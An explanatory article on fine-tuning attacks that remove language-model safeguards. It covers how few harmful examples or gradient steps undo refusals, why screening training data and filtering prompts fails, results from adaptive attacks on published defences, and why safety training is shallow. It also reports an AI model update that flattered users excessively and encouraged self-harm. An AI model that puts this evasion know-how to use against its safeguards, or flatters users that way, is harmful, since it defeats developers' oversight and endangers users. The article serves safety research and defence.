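# Fine-tuning attacks on AI safeguards, and why they are harder to stop than jailbreak prompts

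## What is a fine-tuning attack?

A fine-tuning attack is further training of a language model that removes or weakens its safeguards. A safeguard is anything a developer builds into or around a model to stop it from giving harmful help. The attacker trains the model on example conversations, with the same procedure that companies use to adapt a model to customer service or tax law. The resulting model answers requests that the original declined. An input-based jailbreak, by contrast, is a prompt worded to get such an answer from an unchanged model. The target of a fine-tuning attack may be an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and change, or a closed model whose owner sells fine-tuning as a service.

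### What training changes

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them with a text. The procedure takes the text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for every token that might come next. To produce a reply, the software uses those probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the text and repeats. Any apparent habit of the model, including refusal, is a pattern in these probabilities. For example, after a request for help with a burglary, a safety-trained model gives "Sorry" a high probability as the next word and "First" a low one.

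Training adjusts the model's weights so that its predicted probabilities fit a set of example texts. The usual measure of fit is cross-entropy loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token. The loss is about 0.1 for a probability of 0.9 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. The "correct" token is whichever one comes next in the training text, so the loss doesn't measure whether the text is true or harmful.

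One correction of the weights is a gradient step. The training program works out, for each weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and then shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

where θ stands for the weights, L for the loss and η for the size of the step. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one, so a step that makes one opening word likelier makes the others, taken together, less likely.

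Fine-tuning is the same procedure, continued from the finished weights on a much smaller dataset. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the objective for conversations as

$$\min_{\Delta\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p\,(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta)$$

Each of the m examples has a system prompt s (the operator's standing instructions), a user's message u and the reply a that the trainer wants. The change in the weights is Δθ. An accountancy firm and an attacker minimise the same expression, and only their examples differ.

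### Full-parameter fine-tuning and LoRA

In full-parameter fine-tuning, every weight may change. That gets expensive. For GPT-3, with its 175 billion parameters, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, put the memory needed for training at 1.2 terabytes, and every adapted copy is another 175 billion numbers to store. Their alternative, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, leaves the original weights fixed and learns a small addition to them. Most of a model's weights sit in large matrices. For one such matrix W₀, with d rows and k columns, LoRA substitutes

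$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

Here A has r rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and α is a scaling constant. The rank r is small. A reduces the input vector to r numbers and B maps those to d numbers, so the added term can change the layer's output in at most r independent directions. B starts at zero, so the adapted model initially behaves exactly like the original, and training changes only A and B.

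*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives 4096 as an example of the width of such a matrix. A 4096 by 4096 matrix holds 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, A and B together hold 16 × (4096 + 4096) = 131,072 weights, or 0.8% as many. On GPT-3, Hu and colleagues reduced the trainable share to as little as 0.01%. Training memory fell to 350 gigabytes, and in one configuration the file holding the learned addition was 35 megabytes. After training, anyone can add BA to W₀ to get a model with the same shape and speed as the original.

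Hu and colleagues intended LoRA for ordinary customisation, but it saves an attacker as much computing power and memory as it saves a law firm. LoRA also changes the weights differently from full-parameter fine-tuning, so a defence that works against one may fail against the other.

### Refusal, knowledge and their measures

A refusal safeguard trains a model to decline harmful requests but leaves the underlying knowledge in place. Knowledge restriction, often called unlearning, is training meant to make the model unable to answer questions in a dangerous domain, even when it doesn't refuse. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) treat the two as separate problems with separate measures, and most of the confusion in this area comes from conflating them.

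For refusal the measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that the model answers harmfully. *HarmBench* (2024), a standard framework for such tests, defines it as

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\,(f(x_i),\, y)$$

where f(xᵢ) is the model's reply to test case xᵢ, y is the harmful behaviour that the tester is trying to draw out, and the classifier c returns 1 if the reply exhibits it and 0 if not.

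The only difficult part is c. A common shortcut is to search the reply for stock refusal phrases. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026), which reviews 76 studies, reproduces one such list, which includes "never" and "is not". By that list, a harmful answer that contains the word "never" counts as a refusal. Word matching also undercounts the refusals of fine-tuned models, by an amount that depends on each model's style, according to *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026).

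After harmful fine-tuning, a model can still produce harmful content even when it is likely to open its response with a refusal. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) reports a test of a seven-billion-parameter coding model after such fine-tuning. For 68 of the test requests, the model's probability of opening with a refusal was between 0.6 and 0.9, but it went on to produce harmful content for 52 of them.

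A second language model that reads the whole reply is a better judge, but papers still define success differently. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) lists four definitions in use: breaching a policy, not refusing, giving useful help towards a prohibited goal, and demonstrably completing a task. The success rate may also be the share of single answers that succeed, or the share of requests that succeed at least once in several attempts. Attack success rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare, and it is much safer to compare rates from before and after fine-tuning within one paper, using the same judge.

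Knowledge restriction is instead tested with an exam, usually the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security, each with four options, so guessing gives 25% on average. A model that guessed every answer would score within about 1.4 points of that 95% of the time. The forget set contains the questions the model should no longer be able to answer. The retain set, on which the model should perform as well as before, usually comes from MMLU, a broad exam of general and academic knowledge.

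WMDP's questions are meant to test a proxy for hazardous knowledge, meaning knowledge that is a precursor, neighbour or component of it, because publishing truly dangerous questions and answers would help attackers. Li and colleagues removed 122 biosecurity questions with sensitive content and kept them as a private test. In their view, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, but a model with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, since it may still be unable to combine the facts into a working sequence of steps.

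The same paper reports that an unlearning method called CUT lowered the accuracy of Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, on the biosecurity questions from 65.5% to 29.3%. Its overall MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, although performance on introductory virology and computer security dropped a great deal. A fine-tuning attack on the restricted model succeeds to the extent that it raises accuracy on the biosecurity questions back towards 65.5%.

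### Who does the training

Three situations go under the heading of fine-tuning risk, and they differ in what the defender can still do.

The hardest attack to defend against is the deliberate removal of safeguards from downloaded weights. Attackers train the model on their own or rented hardware, and they choose the data, method and duration without anyone monitoring them. Tamirisa and colleagues limit this attacker only in computing power. They reasonably exclude anyone able to spend a significant fraction of the original training cost, since such a person could train a model without safeguards from scratch.

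Deliberate misuse of a hosted service is more limited because the customer never has direct access to the weights. The customer uploads a dataset, the company runs the training on its own machines, and the customer can then use the resulting model. The company can therefore inspect the data, choose the training method and test the model, but the customer still has some influence on the weights. Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, Stanford HAI, argued in a policy brief (2024) that this brings the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones. It listed OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon as companies that offered customer fine-tuning or had announced plans for it.

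A developer who fine-tunes a model on harmless data can also accidentally remove part of its safety training without noticing. Qi and colleagues imagine a school that adapts a model into a study aid and trusts that the original safety training has survived. This isn't strictly an attack, because nobody intends it, but it works the same way and can contribute to a real one. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* that the developer may publish the weakened model or put it online, where someone with worse intentions may find it.

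### The 2023 demonstration

Qi and colleagues made the problem widely known in October 2023, with experiments covering all three situations. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's hosted service, and they trained Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, themselves with full-parameter fine-tuning. To test the models, they wrote 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories, drawn from the two companies' lists of prohibited uses, and kept them separate from the training examples. GPT-4 graded every reply from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate is the share of replies that scored 5, a fairly strict form of attack success rate.

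| Model | Training data | Harmfulness rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100 harmful examples | 1.8% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | ordinary instructions | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 10 harmful examples | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 100 harmful examples | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | ordinary instructions | 0.3% | 16.1% |

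(GPT-3.5 Turbo has two starting values because the system prompt differed between the experiments.)

Llama-2 gave harmful answers to one of the 330 test instructions (0.3%) before fine-tuning, and to 165 after ten examples and five gradient steps. The ten-example job on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than 20 cents and did not trigger OpenAI's moderation of training data. The developers' safety training had used thousands or millions of examples. The test instructions did not overlap with the training examples, so memorised answers cannot explain the result. Ten examples had changed how the models responded to harmful requests in general.

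The results in the rows for ordinary instructions are in some ways harder to deal with, because a company that screens uploads for harmful content has nothing to find in such data. The dataset was a popular public collection of everyday tasks and answers, with no harmful purpose, and one pass through it was enough to weaken the safeguards. The damage was far smaller than from harmful examples. In both models, requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning got through more readily than those in other categories.

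These numbers are old evidence about today's services. Both models have long been superseded, and Qi and colleagues told OpenAI about their results before publication and expected changes to the service. Newer work supports the finding for open-weight models. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), fine-tuning Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on ten harmful examples with ordinary LoRA led to attack success rates between 72% and 79% on three test sets. Google's smaller Gemma-2-2B ended above 70%. Full-parameter fine-tuning does comparable harm. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) tested a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with no special defence and reports rates of 56% to 76% on one common set of harmful requests, depending on the attacker's data.

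These are small models, but safeguards can also be removed from much larger ones. Dombrowski and colleagues tested Meta's Llama-3 family, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, measuring refusal and knowledge separately. With safeguards intact, most of the models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests about biology. Removing the safeguards, by fine-tuning or by editing the weights directly, raised compliance to as much as 95%.

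Accuracy on the WMDP biology questions was nearly the same with or without safeguards, at around 55% for the smallest model and 85% for the largest. So that refusals wouldn't hide what a model knew, Dombrowski and colleagues compared the probabilities it gave to the letters A, B, C and D instead of using its written answers. The developer's safety training had suppressed the answers without removing the knowledge.

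A low attack success rate on a released model therefore doesn't show how dangerous the model would be without its safeguards. Dombrowski and colleagues estimate how much dangerous help a model would give by multiplying its rate of compliance with dangerous requests by its accuracy on the WMDP benchmark. For most of the intact models, this index stays below 0.05 at every size. Once the safeguards are removed, it rises with size because larger models have more of the relevant knowledge. The index is rough, since it combines willingness to answer dangerous questions with knowledge measured on harmless ones, and it will overstate the danger if models do worse on the dangerous questions. Fine-tuning also lowered the models' accuracy on harmless trivia questions, typically by 10 to 30 percentage points, though larger models lost less.

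## Why is preventing harmful fine-tuning a different problem from filtering prompts?

Someone jailbreaking a model looks for a prompt that gets past its safeguards, without changing the model or the filters the developer set up. Harmful fine-tuning changes the model's weights. If the attacker has those weights on their own computer, no filter runs unless the attacker installs one.

### Two searches

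Let f_θ(x) be the reply that a model with weights θ gives to the prompt x. The judge c, as before, returns 1 if the reply exhibits the harmful behaviour y and 0 if not. Let F equal 1 if the developer's filters block the exchange and 0 if they let it through. The attacker with a prompt has to solve

$$\max_{x}\ c\,(f_\theta(x),\,y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad F(x,\,f_\theta(x))=0$$

and the attacker with the weights has to solve

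$$\max_{\Delta,\,x}\ c\,(f_{\theta+\Delta}(x),\,y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{cost}(\Delta)\le B,\quad U(\theta+\Delta)\ge u$$

Here Δ is the change to the weights, B is the attacker's budget, U is a score for general ability and u is the lowest score the attacker can accept. The condition on U follows the threat model for open-weight models in *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026). The attacker in that threat model wants a model that complies with harmful requests and is still good at other things, so a model that produces harmful text but has lost its fluency would not meet that goal.

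Preventing harmful fine-tuning includes the problem of defending against harmful prompts. An attacker who holds the weights can leave them unchanged (Δ = 0), which uses none of the budget and preserves the model's ability. Any prompt that works on the released model works for this attacker too, as do prompts that the filters would have blocked. A developer who releases weights therefore has to withstand every jailbreak, every weight change within the budget, and any combination of the two.

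Access to a model's weights also makes it easier to find jailbreak prompts. Dombrowski and colleagues point out that some jailbreak methods need direct access to the weights, and that only someone with such access can alter a model's internal states while it runs.

Fine-tuning is also only one way to produce a Δ. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists several others, including pruning (deleting some of the weights), merging two models, and quantisation (storing the weights at lower precision). According to the review, researchers had not yet studied deliberate attacks of these kinds on models trained to resist tampering.

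### How much the attacker can spend

No defense could succeed without the limit B. Casper and colleagues state that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can only hope to make removing them sufficiently difficult. Any claim of tamper resistance therefore needs to specify the attacker's budget.

Tamirisa and colleagues define the defender's task for such a compute-bounded attacker. They write θ_G for the released weights with a safeguard G built in, and they call G tamper-resistant if a safety score stays high after a broad range of strong attacks. Taken strictly, that is a worst case:

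$$\max_{G}\ \min_{A\in\mathcal{A}_B}\ S\big(A(\theta_G)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad U(\theta_G)\ge u_G$$

A is an attack that turns the released weights into new ones, and 𝒜_B is the set of all attacks that the budget allows. For knowledge restriction, the safety score S is the error rate on the forget set. For refusal it is one minus the attack success rate. The developer needs the condition on U because overwriting the weights with random noise would also give strong tamper resistance, as Tamirisa and colleagues observe, but nobody could use the resulting model. (A model that refuses every request is the equivalent for jailbreaks.)

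The two threat models give the attacker different goals, which affects how to interpret the results. Tamirisa and colleagues require only the developer's released model to have general ability, and their attacker wants only the lowest safety score. Zloczower and colleagues' attacker also needs the tampered model to remain useful. Tamirisa and colleagues also leave out jailbreaks and test refusal with requests from a fixed list. A good score on such a test shows that the safeguard survived certain weight changes, but a better prompt might still have worked on the same tampered model.

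Their example of a reasonable limit is 500 gradient steps, far below the upper bound mentioned earlier, a significant fraction of the cost of the original training. Casper and colleagues estimate that even an attack of several thousand steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, though they leave open whether suitable training data would be hard to get. Zloczower and colleagues repeat a rule of thumb from older research on attacks against machine learning, that hardly any realistic attacker can run 100 iterations but not 1,000. A limit of 500 steps is useful for comparing defences, but not much use for predicting what a real attacker would do.

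Research on prompts usually sets no such limit. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) assume that the attacker has plenty of computing power and ask only whether a defence can be broken. In their view, a defence that a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can break within 24 hours does not offer the kind of security that cryptography does. By that standard, a safeguard that fails after a few thousand gradient steps, which take little computing power, would not count as security either, though it may still deter less determined attackers.

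### Filters, patches and monitoring

Dombrowski and colleagues sort safeguards into four groups by how much control the developer needs over the system running the model. A developer can limit what the model has learned or train it to refuse, and both of these safeguards are built into the weights. Control measures, such as filters on prompts and replies, run outside the model. Access rules let a provider ban a user or withdraw a model. For open-weight models, only the safeguards in the weights remain, and an attacker can change those weights.

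A developer can publish a filter with the weights, and Casper and colleagues think this can be very valuable. An honest company that builds a product on the model may well want to use the filter, but anyone running the model on their own machine can easily switch it off. On a hosted service, a jailbreak has to get past both the model's refusal training and the filters, and the provider can improve the filters without retraining the model.

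In both problems the attacker moves after seeing the defence, as Nasr and colleagues note in their paper's title. A hosted provider that discovers a successful jailbreak can change the filter, retrain the model or take it offline, and the attacker has to start again. The developer of an open-weight model can't change the defence on copies it has already released. Zloczower and colleagues describe the developer as committing to a fixed defence before release, while the attacker studies the weights and then decides how long to train. More defensive training before release doesn't remove the attacker's advantage, because the attacker can always train for longer. The developer can, however, attack its own model before release, as OpenAI did with its open-weight gpt-oss models.

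Casper and colleagues illustrate the point about patches with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, which had over three million downloads a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face at the time of writing. A developer can make such a model harder to find by no longer distributing it, but existing copies will keep working. The fault in GPT-4o arose accidentally in training rather than from an attack, but the same remedy is available against a jailbreak.

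A hosted provider also has a chance of noticing an attack. It can check who its customers are, look for patterns of misuse and enforce its terms of use. Most jailbreaks take several attempts, and on a hosted service every failed attempt passes through the provider's computers. But a fine-tuning attack on downloaded weights happens in private, and the resulting model is hard to trace because people often modify and redistribute open-weight models many times, in different countries. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. That count includes only models that their makers chose to share, so nobody knows the full number.

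### Searching text and searching weights

The two searches also differ mathematically. A prompt is a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000²⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰ different sequences of 20 tokens, and an attacker can't move gradually from one to another. The model converts each token into a vector, and an attacker with the weights can calculate which way to move that vector to make a harmful answer more likely. But the new vector usually won't correspond to any token, so the attacker has to use a nearby token instead, and its effect may be quite different.

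Nasr and colleagues found that gradient-based prompt attacks are still unreliable, and they generally recommend methods that work directly on the text. Gradient-based attacks also take a lot of computation. One well-known example tries 256,000 candidates (512 at each of 500 steps) to produce a string of only 20 tokens.

Weights are continuous numbers, so this difficulty disappears. Any small change to them gives another working model, and the training program calculates the exact gradient of the loss for all of them at once. The attacker can therefore apply the gradient step from the previous section without rounding, and does not need to find clever wording. The changed weights also affect every later prompt, including plainly worded requests, whereas a jailbreak has to be included in each conversation.

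An attacker who fine-tunes a model can leave the search to a standard algorithm, while good prompt attacks still depend on human inventiveness. Nasr and colleagues held an online competition in which more than 500 participants attacked defended language models through text. On a selected set of cases, the team's automated search succeeded in 69%, and the human participants, taken together, succeeded in all of them. Fine-tuning is more like attacking image classifiers, the programs that decide whether a picture shows, say, a cat or a dog. Pixel values can change by tiny amounts, and researchers found that simple gradient algorithms that take little compute could break defended classifiers far more effectively than any human.

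However, an exact gradient does not guarantee success. It describes how the loss changes only near the current weights, and the loss on the attacker's examples is only a proxy for the attacker's goal, a model that is both harmful and useful.

### A second way for the defender to win

A jailbreak doesn't change the model's weights, so the model is just as capable afterwards, but fine-tuning can make it less capable. When Dombrowski and colleagues removed the safeguards from ordinary models, fine-tuning reduced the quality of answers to harmless open-ended questions more than editing the weights directly did.

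A developer defending weights can also stop an attack by making harmful fine-tuning ruin the model, an option that a defender against prompts doesn't have. The attacker needs a single Δ that both produces a harmful reply and keeps U(θ + Δ) at or above u. The developer succeeds if every Δ within the attacker's budget fails at least one of these conditions, and some defences try to make harmful fine-tuning fail the second. An evaluator therefore has to measure general ability during the attack as well, because a high attack success rate is of little use to the attacker if the model can no longer write a coherent paragraph.

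The option is less useful than it may appear, because an attacker who ruins one copy still has the original download and can start again with different data or stop the training earlier. To offer much protection, the trap has to work against nearly every attack within the budget.

### Hosted fine-tuning

When a company sells fine-tuning as a service, the customer influences Δ only through the training examples. The provider can again use the filter F, and it also controls how the training runs and whether the customer may use the resulting model.

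The obvious first step is to screen the training data. According to Microsoft's Azure documentation as of March 2025, a customer's training job fails if an automatic check finds harmful content above a set severity level. The customer then gets a message naming the categories, such as violence or self-harm, and Microsoft does not charge for the failed job.

Checking fine-tuning examples one at a time cannot be sufficient, because a dataset can be harmful even when every example in it looks harmless. Experiments with everyday instructions exposed this weakness in 2023, and Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) also showed it in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*.

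A provider can also interfere with the training itself. One way is to mix examples of refusals into the customer's data, so that the training program minimises

$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{customer}}(\theta)+\lambda\,L_{\text{safety}}(\theta)$$

The second term is the cross-entropy on correct refusals of harmful requests, and λ sets how much it counts. If the customer's examples are harmless, the two terms need not conflict much, and the second counteracts the accidental loss of refusals. If the customer's examples teach the model to answer similar harmful requests, the terms conflict, and the outcome depends on λ and on how many examples there are of each kind. The provider can also change how much individual examples count. Zloczower and colleagues describe a method called Antibody, part of which does this during the customer's training. They leave that part out of their analysis because it only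 works if the provider controls the training. Someone with downloaded weights would omit it, along with the safety term.

The provider can test a fine-tuned model before the customer gets to use it. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Supervised fine-tuning*, the company assesses each fine-tuned model in 13 categories, including hate, instructions for self-harm, sexual content involving minors, and advice on committing illegal acts. Each category has a pass threshold, and if too many examples in one category fail, OpenAI blocks the model from deployment and tells the customer which categories were responsible. Microsoft's documentation describes a similar evaluation between training and deployment.

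Testing whether the fine-tuned model still refuses harmful requests is probably the most useful check a provider makes before deployment, because it doesn't depend on what the training data looked like. It can catch models that lost their refusals through harmless data as well as those trained maliciously. But it covers only a sample of requests, and OpenAI advises customers to run their own evaluations.

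Finally, the provider can filter the finished model's inputs and outputs. The big cloud companies let business customers adjust some of these filters but not others. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, allows changes to the moderation of its Nova Lite and Nova Pro models but always enforces certain controls, including those that prevent harm to children and preserve privacy. Google Cloud also has some filters that customers cannot configure and others whose thresholds they can set. An attacker who fine-tunes away a model's refusals on such a service still has to get the answers past these filters.

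As of October 2026, OpenAI is closing its public fine-tuning service in stages. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, organisations that had never used fine-tuning lost access on 7 May 2026. Since 2 July, only organisations that have used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days can start new training, and on 6 January 2027 new training will end for them too. Models that customers have already fine-tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires the models on which they are based. OpenAI doesn't give a reason in the notice, so the closure isn't evidence that the service was too hard to protect. A provider can withdraw fine-tuning in this way only if its model is closed.

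Other companies still offer fine-tuning. Microsoft (2026) announced in April that customers could train OpenAI's o4-mini from more than 13 Azure regions at lower prices. The training uses reinforcement fine-tuning, in which the model learns from scores for its answers instead of from example answers. Google's *Fine-tune Gemini on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* is a tutorial for training Gemini 3.5 Flash on a customer's own examples. Hosted fine-tuning therefore remains a problem, even if the service on which researchers first demonstrated it is being phased out.

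Casper and colleagues also mention that a developer who plans to release a model's weights can first offer fine-tuning on its own servers and watch what people do with it. The developer would usually not want to restrict the training data, because it wants to see realistic misuse while it can still change the safeguards or call off the release.

### Is it really harder?

Nobody has solved prompt filtering either, so the contrast is easy to overstate. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, adapting their methods to each one. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates close to zero.

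| Type of defence | Defence | Success of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% |
| Extra instructions in the prompt | RPO | 96% to 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Training on known attacks | StruQ | every case tested |
| Training on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | above 90% |
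| Separate filter | PIGuard | 71% |
| Check that relies on a secret | Data Sentinel | every case tested |
| Check that relies on a secret | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

MetaSecAlign, a typical case, let through 2% of attacks from a fixed list of known ones, but 96% of attacks tailored to it. Combining several filters did not solve the problem. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters worth having because they stop unsophisticated attackers, but only as a limited part of any defence.

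Only two of the 12 defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, were tested against jailbreaks in the sense used here. The other ten were tested against prompt injection, a related threat in which someone plants instructions in material the model reads, such as an email, to make it act against its user. The success rates come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the defences.

The automated attack on the filters also received each filter's confidence score after every attempt, which a commercial service doesn't need to reveal. But the human participants succeeded in every case that Nasr and colleagues evaluated, even with limited information and feedback. The table is therefore strong evidence that a skilled and patient attacker can get past a fixed prompt defence, but the experiments did not measure how much a provider gains by banning suspicious accounts or patching a filter between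 attempts.

Defenses against fine-tuning do no better. In Casper and colleagues' review, ordinary safety training and unlearning consistently failed within dozens of steps of adversarial fine-tuning. Developers of tamper-resistant methods often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but when other researchers tested such methods, the best withstood only several hundred steps. If "harder to stop" means that determined attackers succeed more often, the evidence does not show that fine-tuning attacks are harder to stop than jailbreak prompts, because determined attackers defeat nearly all defenses against both.

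For a beginner, jailbreaking is easier than fine-tuning. It takes an account and some patience, while fine-tuning takes a copy of the weights, a set of examples, suitable hardware and some technical skill. The hardware can be an obstacle for the largest models. Dombrowski and colleagues' software handles models of up to about 300 billion parameters on a single machine, but that machine needs eight H100 processors, which are data-centre equipment. Small models cost little to fine-tune, and renting hardware reduces the cost for large ones.

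These obstacles also matter less than they seem to, because only one person has to overcome them. Once that person uploads the altered model, anyone can download it and ask questions in plain language. People share jailbreak prompts too, but a company that hosts its own model can read the forums where those prompts appear and block them. It has no comparable way to disable an altered model on someone else's computer.

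The claim is well supported in two respects. For any given model, a developer who releases the weights has more to defend against than one who hosts the model, since attackers can use any prompt and also make any weight change they can afford. That developer also has fewer defences, because it can no longer detect an attack, block it or correct the fault. The provider of a hosted model can do all three, so a prompt filter can be useful even if attackers sometimes get through. A safeguard in released weights has to work against attacks its developer has not yet seen, for as long as anyone keeps a copy.

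## Why does a little further training undo a safeguard?

The leading explanation is that safety training mostly suppresses abilities that a model already has. During pre-training, a language model learns to predict an enormous collection of text, some of it harmful. Safety training comes later and uses far less data. It makes refusals more likely but leaves most of what the model learned in place. An attacker therefore only has to restore access to an existing ability, which takes much less training than teaching a new one.

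The 2023 experiments already suggested that safeguards suppress knowledge a model still has. Ten training examples can't have taught GPT-3.5 Turbo how to answer 330 different harmful requests, so most of the content must have come from pre-training. Consistent with this, Dombrowski and colleagues found that Llama-3 models have about as much knowledge of biology with their refusals as without them. But neither result explains why fine-tuning removes the suppression so quickly. Two papers from 2024 offered explanations, one based on the opening words of a reply and the other on a small part of the weights. Later work has confirmed parts of both explanations and corrected the rest.

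### The opening of the reply

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared two open-weight chat models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Google's Gemma-7B, with their base models, which had not yet had safety training. Given the same 330 harmful instructions, the Llama chat model began 96% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the Gemma chat model began 97% with "I am unable".

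The researchers then gave each pair of models the same harmful requests together with harmful answers, and measured how much the two models' predictions differed at each position k of the answer:

$$D_k=\sum_{v} p_{\text{aligned}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})\,\log\frac{p_{\text{aligned}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})}{p_{\text{base}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})}$$

The sum runs over all possible next tokens v. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models' predictions are identical. The divergence was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards. Once a harmful answer had begun, the safety-trained model continued it much as the base model would have.

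A little arithmetic shows why that is fragile. The probability of a whole harmful answer h is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token:

$$p(h\mid x)=p(h_1\mid x)\times p(h_{>1}\mid x,h_1)$$

Suppose safety training lowers the probability of a harmful answer's opening tokens from 0.5 to 0.001 but doesn't change the probability of the rest given that opening. The full answer becomes 500 times less likely, but anything that restores the opening's probability also restores the full answer's. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat went on to produce harmful content in 42% of cases.

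Even a base model gives far fewer harmful answers when its reply has to start with a refusal. The Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but to only 2.1% when its reply had to start with "I apologize, but I cannot". For the Gemma base model, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Text that begins with an apology like this usually continues with a refusal, and a model can learn that pattern from ordinary pre-training.

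Fine-tuning on harmful answers first changes the model's predictions for these opening tokens. A model computes a score for every possible token and converts the scores into probabilities. If it gives the next token in the training answer probability p, the derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to that token's score is −(1 − p). The derivative's magnitude, which determines how strongly training pushes the score up, is therefore 0.99 when p is 0.01 but only 0.1 when p is 0.9. A safety-trained model gives very low probability to the first words of a harmful answer and much higher probability to the later ones, so the early gradient steps mainly change the opening. Qi and colleagues observed this when they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

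The evidence so far is a correlation between where the weight updates act and what happens to refusals. The same paper also reports an intervention, which is better evidence. The researchers added a training penalty that kept the probabilities of the first five tokens close to their original values. After training on the harmful examples, the attack success rate on Llama was 4.6% with the penalty and 88.9% without it. On Gemma, the rates were 1.9% and 81.6%. This shows that changes to the probabilities of the opening tokens caused most of the damage, though only a provider that runs the training can impose such a penalty.

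The safeguard's reliance on the first few tokens of a reply is only part of the cause. Qi and colleagues also made a "deeper" version of Llama-2-7B-Chat by training it on 256 examples in which a reply starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. Starting the model's reply with five harmful tokens succeeded in 2.8% of cases, compared with 42% for the original. Fine-tuning on harmful data still broke the deeper model's safeguard, although in several tests less thoroughly than the original's.

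The depth of a safeguard depends on how the developer trains the model. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, with a version that proceeds in stages. Averaged over three models, the staged version suppressed the text between the 20th and 100th tokens of an unsafe answer 2.7 times as strongly as standard training did. This made the models more resistant to harmful openings supplied by someone else, but the 2024 experiment shows that such resistance does not guarantee protection against fine-tuning.

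The internal signal that a reply is harmful also persists deep into the reply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) examines hidden states, the vectors a model computes for each token at each layer. If a tester inserts the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn, the hidden states at those tokens separate harmful from harmless replies, more clearly the further the reply has gone. The shallow part of safety training is thus the link between this signal and the decision to refuse.

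### A small part of the weights

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied Llama-2-chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They found that about 3% of the weights matter for refusing but hardly matter for ordinary tasks. Deleting these weights raised the attack success rate from zero to over 90%. The researchers also divided each weight matrix into independent directions, or ranks, and found that about 2.5% of those were critical to refusal.

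Wei and colleagues counted any reply without a typical refusal phrase as a success, a method with known faults. Their description of the models' ordinary abilities as mostly intact also needs some qualification. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 0.58 on six standard tests before the deletion, and the researchers accepted any average above 0.5 afterwards. Guessing would average about 0.375, so a model scoring just above 0.5 has lost a good part of its ability. In a milder case, however, 71% of plain harmful requests succeeded and the average stayed at 0.58.

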